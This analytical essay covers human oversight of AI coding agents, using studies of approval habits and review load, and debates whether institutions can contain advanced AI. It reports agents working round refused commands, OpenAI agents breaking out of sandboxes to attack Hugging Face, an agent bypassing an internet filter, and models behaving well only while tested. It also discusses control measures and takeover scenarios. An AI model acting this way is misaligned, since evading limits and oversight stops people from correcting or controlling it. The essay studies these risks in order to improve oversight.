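An engineer who must approve every command that a coding agent runs has formal control over it. She has effective control only if she could notice a harmful command and stop it in time. To do that, she has to see what the command will do, know enough to judge it, and have time to think.

A record of approvals doesn't show whether the person approving has effective control. Suppose two engineers each get 200 requests from an agent in a day, two of which would do serious damage, and each engineer refuses 14. One reads every request and refuses both dangerous ones. The other refuses requests roughly at random, so he has only a 7% chance of stopping any given dangerous one. Both approve 93% of requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites the same approval rate for users of Anthropic's Claude Code,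 but we can't tell from the rate alone which engineer those users resemble.

### How far firms let agents go

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that firms were already using. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Of the responses, 86 concerned systems in production or being piloted. Among the 60 respondents in this group who said how long their agents worked alone, 68% reported at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% reported fewer than five.

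A limit on steps is a poor measure of what an agent can do in each one, since a single command can delete a database. The interviews are more informative. Sixteen of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each stage but can't change the order or add stages. Another team's agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change anything. Other teams checked an agent's changes in a sandbox first, or gave the agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sandbox.

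Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability mainly through the design of the system around the model. People who regard AI as a normal technology would expect this kind of cautious, gradual adoption. But the study concentrated on successful deployments, so it can't show that firms with looser limits failed more often. Many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks. The interviewed teams gave security less attention than quality, although 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data.

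Half of the interviewed teams said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3. Developers have since replaced these with models that can work alone for much longer, and firms may have loosened their limits on agents.

Anthropic has more direct evidence on how long agents run, though it sells the agent it studied. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines a "turn" as the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before declining somewhat. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. A later Anthropic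 analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 put average use at 20 hours a week, which is enough time for users to form habits.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people interrupt for many reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching helps only if the person can react before the action is complete.

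### Who reads the requests?

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Among those 107, 47.7% said they read an agent's requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, he would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

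Even these answers may make firms look better than they are. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the people interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent.

About three-quarters of respondents looked more closely at an agent's requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator access. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, as long as people can tell from a request whether it is dangerous.

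One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while fixing a bug. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits behind the refusals. Each refusal had blocked one action but left other ways to get the same result, so someone can have the power to approve or refuse every request and still lose control of the task.

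A year earlier, in July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, had interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents heavily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers and sells such agents. The developers put effort into instructing agents and agreeing on plans with them, but rarely watched them work. They mostly reviewed the code afterwards, and they had developed four shortcuts:

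- they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done;
- they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- they skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd;
- they trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Using tests as a shortcut is reasonable if someone has checked the tests, but sometimes the agent writes those too. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is riskier, because developers are least able to notice mistakes there. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month before. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go. He had formal control over the whole feature but probably very little effective control.

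Others were stricter. One developer approved every line individually because colleagues would make decisions that depended on his knowing exactly how the code worked. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so skipping live monitoring was safer than it would be with an agent that works for hours.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of an unnamed, mid-sized software company to examine review across the whole company, which interviews can't show. It follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed within a year. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools.

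Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The company also had more developers, so total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle on average. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

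The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review, meanwhile, rose from about 19% to 84%. Since the total had tripled, these percentages hide how the amount of work changed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, they imply roughly the following:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
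|---|---|---|
| Someone reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Someone approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were reviewing more than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed had grown ninefold. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the middle row doesn't measure carelessness. Still, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

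The code did not obviously get worse. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human reviewers might have caught few of the problems in the changes they no longer reviewed, or the automated reviewers may have caught as many. He and colleagues warn that their measures don't capture undetected defects, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. If an automated reviewer runs on the same model that wrote the code, it may also miss the same faults.

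*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows a similar pattern in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the gap comes from who these contributors are and how they work.

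Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers may turn to AI reviewers because they have more changes to review than they can handle. If so, a firm can end up with AI reviewing AI-written code without anyone having decided that this was a good way to check it.

### How oversight weakens

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, which support some parts of the argument more strongly than others.

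Oversight starts to weaken because an agent produces plans, commands, reasoning and code faster than anyone can read them, and the overseer usually has other work to do. The company that He and colleagues studied is good evidence for this first stage, since its reviewers fell behind within months.

Habit also weakens oversight. When nearly every request is harmless, approving quickly is almost always the right choice, and a person who approves hundreds of requests stops reading them. The survey answers about growing less careful support this, though researchers have measured the effect more often with security warnings than with agents. People also tend to accept a suggestion more readily if they see it before forming their own view.

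Loss of skill takes longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet still have to take over in the rare and difficult cases. One of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed struggled to change even a font size because the agent had written the code. This shows unfamiliarity with one program but doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that is very weak evidence of whether an engineer can still recognise a dangerous command.

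The last part is a feedback loop. Developers may treat people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and train later models on them. If tired people approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training will favour such summaries, which will make the next reviewer less likely to look further. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. If it did, the effect would reach every firm that used the model.

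One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise a step in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This reply is convincing for someone who approves actions one at a time, but less so for an organisation, which can adapt by changing what it asks people to approve.

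### Limits that don't depend on attention

A read-only permission works just as well late in the day, when an overseer may be tired. Firms can also narrow the task, require a pause before anything irreversible, or keep backups, so that an overseer who misses a mistake can still undo it. About half of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey set limits before the agent started, and nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of access.

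Anthropic's figures suggest that such limits are common. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents running on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, though Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none. People were less involved in the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

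Setting rules for an agent in advance doesn't always help. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own rules beforehand. The rules stopped less overreach than either other method. Most of the rules people wrote were set to "ask me", which sent the decision back to them during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. An "ask me" rule keeps a person formally in control, but it helps only if they pay attention when asked.

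Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving reviewers' attention for decisions that need it. An agent can finish a piece of work and present all the changes at once, so that a reviewer can see how they fit together. The reviewer can write down her own judgement before seeing the agent's. Firms can rotate people between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and avoid assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from a quick approval.

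A firm can also measure effective control directly by planting harmful requests among the ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewer stops. The two engineers who each approved 93% of requests would get very different scores. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. A reviewer who misses most of the planted requests may have too much to read, in which case blaming her won't help.

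Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. It has an interest in this conclusion because such a rule would make its agents slower to use, but the evidence on habitual approval also supports it. A rule requiring firms to show that their reviewers catch planted errors would be harder to satisfy through habitual approval.

Most of this evidence comes from software, where oversight is comparatively easy because people can run and test code, compare versions and usually restore the old one. When an AI agent working in insurance makes a mistake, people may not discover it until a patient's treatment is delayed or somebody loses money, and by then the agent may have handled hundreds of similar cases.

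### The model and the limits around it

These studies fit the network picture well in one respect. Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the product and how people supervise it. The longest turns it measured grew steadily between model releases and did not jump at each new release, which suggests that changes in users and in the product contributed. Someone who knew only the model could not have predicted how long it would run unattended at a particular firm.

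The model's contribution is harder to determine. He and colleagues looked for a jump in the company's output after each of three model releases and, as a check, after an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they could not separate the effect of better models from everything else that was changing.

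Other findings support the agent picture. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that they kept an old model alongside a new one because switching could break a workflow that had run well. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Product features may account for some of these questions. But if the model learned the habit in training, it gives some protection even at a firm where nobody is watching the agent.

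The limits firms set also depend on what they assume about the model. A check after every ten steps is a good safeguard against unintentional mistakes, but it may be a poor one if the agent uses those steps to look for a way round the check, as OpenAI's agents did with their separate sandboxes.

A firm that wants to raise its limit from ten steps to a hundred needs evidence about both the model and its own staff.

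## Does the choice of picture change whether institutions can contain advanced AI?

A firm that raises its coding agent's limit from ten steps to a hundred can lower it again the next week. Containing advanced AI would mean doing this on a much larger scale, with companies, courts and governments setting limits they can enforce. People disagree about whether this is possible, and their views don't divide according to which of the two pictures of agency they hold.

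### Limits outside the system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the more hopeful that institutions can contain advanced AI. They published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 and restated its argument a few months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). The guide describes many steps between a more capable model and its effects on society. Developers have to turn the model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene however fast the models improve.

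Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, no amount of intelligence would shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years. They don't use "normal" to mean harmless or predictable. They compare AI to electricity, and note that the harm some chatbots did by flattering their users surprised most observers.

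They claim that people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their methods include audits, monitoring and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. For instance, they would rely more on email filters to stop fraudulent emails than on training models to refuse to write them.

The word "outside" is the argument's weak point, because a limit can be outside a system's design and still within its reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to redesign themselves, because they found a flaw in the software store that was supposed to be their only link to the outside world. A two-year trial is much harder to bypass than a password, but an AI system might persuade the people running it to skip steps.

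Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes human approval look like a weaker barrier, though it doesn't refute the prediction, because donating isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

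### Models as a kind of market

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises a huge amount of information about what people make and want, but loses most of the detail, and a large model does something similar with text and images. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. A follow-up paper, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to think of such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

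On this view, containing AI means building institutions around it, as people did with earlier social technologies. Societies developed editing, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these institutions took sustained effort, worked unevenly and needed constant revision. Some also came late. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed.

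The comparison also shows that something without goals can be hard to control. Central banks had reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building.

Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals, and that AI systems were still very far from doing this in 2025. That assessment fits a model that answers questions better than it fits the agents of July 2026, which worked for days, changed their plans when these failed and set themselves sub-goals that nobody had assigned. The paper allows for more agent-like systems in the future, so the incident doesn't contradict it, but its argument now applies to fewer of the systems people worry about.

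### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect institutions to lose

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a sufficiently capable system would defeat any institutions surrounding it. As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, they argue that nobody can predict a system's future behaviour from its weights. They also argue that training may make it pursue goals as persistently as a strong chess program does, but that developers can't choose exactly which goals.

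AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes one of the book's examples. OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into several computers, one of which the programmers had forgotten to start. The model found an opening elsewhere, started that computer and finished the task.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they can predict the result of a conflict with a superintelligent system without predicting its moves, just as anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur. The system could think far faster than people, copy itself in minutes, and begin by paying or blackmailing people to act for it. They think testing offers little reassurance because a system weak enough to test safely differs too much from one that could kill everyone.

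They do, however, place their hopes in an institution, an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. So they think governments might contain AI companies, but not the superintelligence those companies might build. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call trying to counter or contain such systems "a dicey affair", which is milder than the book's title.

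Kraus replies that intelligence isn't the same as power. Better security could stop a system from stealing its own weights, cheap models could monitor its messages, and other AI agents might oppose it. He also sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between systems that are safe to study and systems too dangerous to survive. Without such a break, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

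Kraus finds the book's takeover story implausible partly because its intelligence agencies keep blaming human hackers for an AI system's attacks. The July incident partly supports him. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was, and OpenAI hadn't noticed yet.

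### An argument between two camps

The most direct exchange about containment is between Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project accepts that control is useful while AI is close to human ability. Control helps humanity survive in one version of the scenario, but the project expects it to fail later.

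The AI Futures Project borrows the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password stops everyone except Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, which nothing can stop. Spy agencies therefore check whether their officers are loyal, and the project thinks developers will likewise need AI systems that don't want to get past the controls. This is a fair point about very capable opponents, but spy agencies also limit each officer to the secrets the job requires, because loyalty checks sometimes fail.

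The two camps disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. These figures depend heavily on which doctors answered and what counts as a decision.

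The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about containment, which is that the most cautious users matter less than the boldest. The important adopters in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A hospital may take years to approve a new tool, but an AI company can use its latest model the day training ends. The July attack came from inside an AI company, before the research model had reached any customers.

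In November 2025 the two teams published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, that no current system should have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions, and that independent auditors should examine frontier systems during and after training. They also agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. The three *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts for its arrival ranged from 2030 to 2035.

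*AI 2027* predicts that every kind of control except alignment will fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think strong AGI would have to develop slowly, through contact with the real world, but they accept that their view will have failed if someone builds and deploys it within a decade. Both sides had agreed that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods before strong AGI, but the July agents worked alone for days.

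### Same picture, opposite forecasts

The agent picture doesn't by itself imply that containment will fail. If dangerous aims are in the weights, a developer that finds them can retrain or deactivate every copy at once. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that containment will fail because they also think that developers can't find or remove the aims, and that the system will be much more capable than its opponents.

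The network picture doesn't imply that containment will succeed either. Narayanan and Kapoor find many places to intervene in the network. Kulveit and colleagues, who described gradual disempowerment, look at much the same network but fear that its institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. A regulator that relied on AI for its work and on AI companies for its budget might still enforce rules, but not necessarily in the public's interest.

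The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies another pessimistic idea, the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident", to the July attack. Perrow used the term for a failure that people should expect in any system whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. Adding a safeguard can make things worse because it adds another part, and OpenAI's shared software store was one such part.

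Forecasts about containment seem to depend less on the choice of picture than on whether the people who set a limit can notice a breach and respond in time, and whether they will still want to respond when doing so requires sacrifices. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises that simulated a loss of control at an AI company and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

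### Four means of containment

The choice of picture matters more when someone has to choose a safeguard, because each one assumes something about where the behaviour comes from.

| Means | Assumption about agency | How it fails if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access and permissions | The harm depends on what surrounds the model | A model with a persistent aim looks for a route that nobody closed |
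| Outside audit of a model | The model's tendencies go wherever it goes | A model that passes the audit does harm in a setting the auditor didn't test |
| Liability | People and companies shape the behaviour and respond to costs | The company wants a safe model but can't remove its aim |
| Halting training or deployment | The danger comes from this model or training run | Another model in similar surroundings does the same thing |

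Limiting AI agents' permissions has broad support. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists least privilege among ten principles for managing agents. It adds that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, and that none of these can make agents safe alone.

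How much protection a barrier gives depends on how often a system tries to cross it. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. An agent that runs into the barrier by mistake ten times a year has about a 1% chance of getting through that year. If agents deliberately try 5,000 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.3%. A firm that assumes its agents only make mistakes could therefore badly overestimate how well the barrier protects it.

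Auditors who examine a company's controls as well as its model can catch some problems that testing the model alone would miss. But a model that detects a test may behave well until the test ends, and Bengio and colleagues describe behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so an auditor may have to check oversight that its own operators struggle to understand.

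After the July attack, METR proposed investigations that would draw on both pictures. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove an agent's behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they would also remove parts of that data to see how the behaviour changed. The investigators who went to OpenAI had far less access than METR proposed.

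Liability is limited on either picture, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could earn $5 billion from a system that has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $1 billion and it has a financial reason to go ahead. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller harms, but probably no insurer could cover this one.

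Halting is the only one of the four that works without anyone understanding the model, but it has to happen before copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control. Halting every developer at once would also require a powerful authority. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan objects that many defences against superintelligence would concentrate power and make society less resilient. For people who mainly fear what governments and companies will do with AI, a global halt could increase the danger.

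### What stopped in 2026

Several companies halted some of their work in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused, for two weeks, part of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

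On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as saying it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

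Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. Someone who holds the agent picture would hope for this response, since the company found a tendency in the model and didn't pass it on to customers. But cancelling a release protects only people outside the company from what customers might do with the model. It would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during an internal test.

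These halts show that stopping is technically possible and that companies will sometimes do it despite the drawbacks. They were also voluntary, as no court or regulator ordered them and the companies decided how long they would last. In July, the only outsider that stopped the agents was Hugging Face, which locked them out of its own systems.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Critch's account of competition predicts this kind of change. Six months later Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its training, though this pause was much narrower than the one it had once promised.

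On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Signing it stopped nothing. Gizmodo reported that on October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". That could matter if Clayton gets the authority to halt a model, which a voluntary accord can't give him.

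An audit law such as the one in Illinois can prevent a company from declining an audit, but an unfavourable audit does not contain an AI system unless someone can act on it. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it, and it can fine companies that refuse. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, however, so they fit a release like GPT-6.1 Astra better than a research model that never leaves its developer.

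### What would change minds

Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor can take this as support for their view, because it means ordinary engineering can address the problem. But companies had those methods and didn't use them, as people who worry about competition would expect. The finding will support optimism only if companies now adopt the methods and similar incidents become rarer.

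A direct test would measure how often successive AI models escape from two sets of controls, one left unchanged and one improved by a team of defenders at the pace a normal company could manage. If the escape rate from the improved controls stayed near 2% over several generations of models, the *AI 2027* authors should become more hopeful about control. If it rose from 2% to 10% and then 40% despite the defenders' best efforts, Narayanan and Kapoor should become less hopeful. They have said they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves without people.

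Farrell and colleagues should reconsider their view if fresh copies of a model kept pursuing an aim nobody had assigned, even in very different settings. Aims that disappeared whenever the task changed would support their view.

Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to persuade with evidence, because they expect to learn little about stronger systems from success with weaker ones. That position is consistent, but it rules out most of the evidence anyone could collect safely. Their argument starts from the claim that nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights. It would be weaker if researchers could examine a new model's weights and correctly predict how it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

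How OpenAI ends its September pause would be informative for anyone who fears that institutions will stop serving people. OpenAI could wait until outsiders had confirmed that the new safeguards worked, even if it lost customers by waiting. If it instead resumed as soon as a rival released a better model, with the safeguards still untested, competition would have determined how long the pause lasted.
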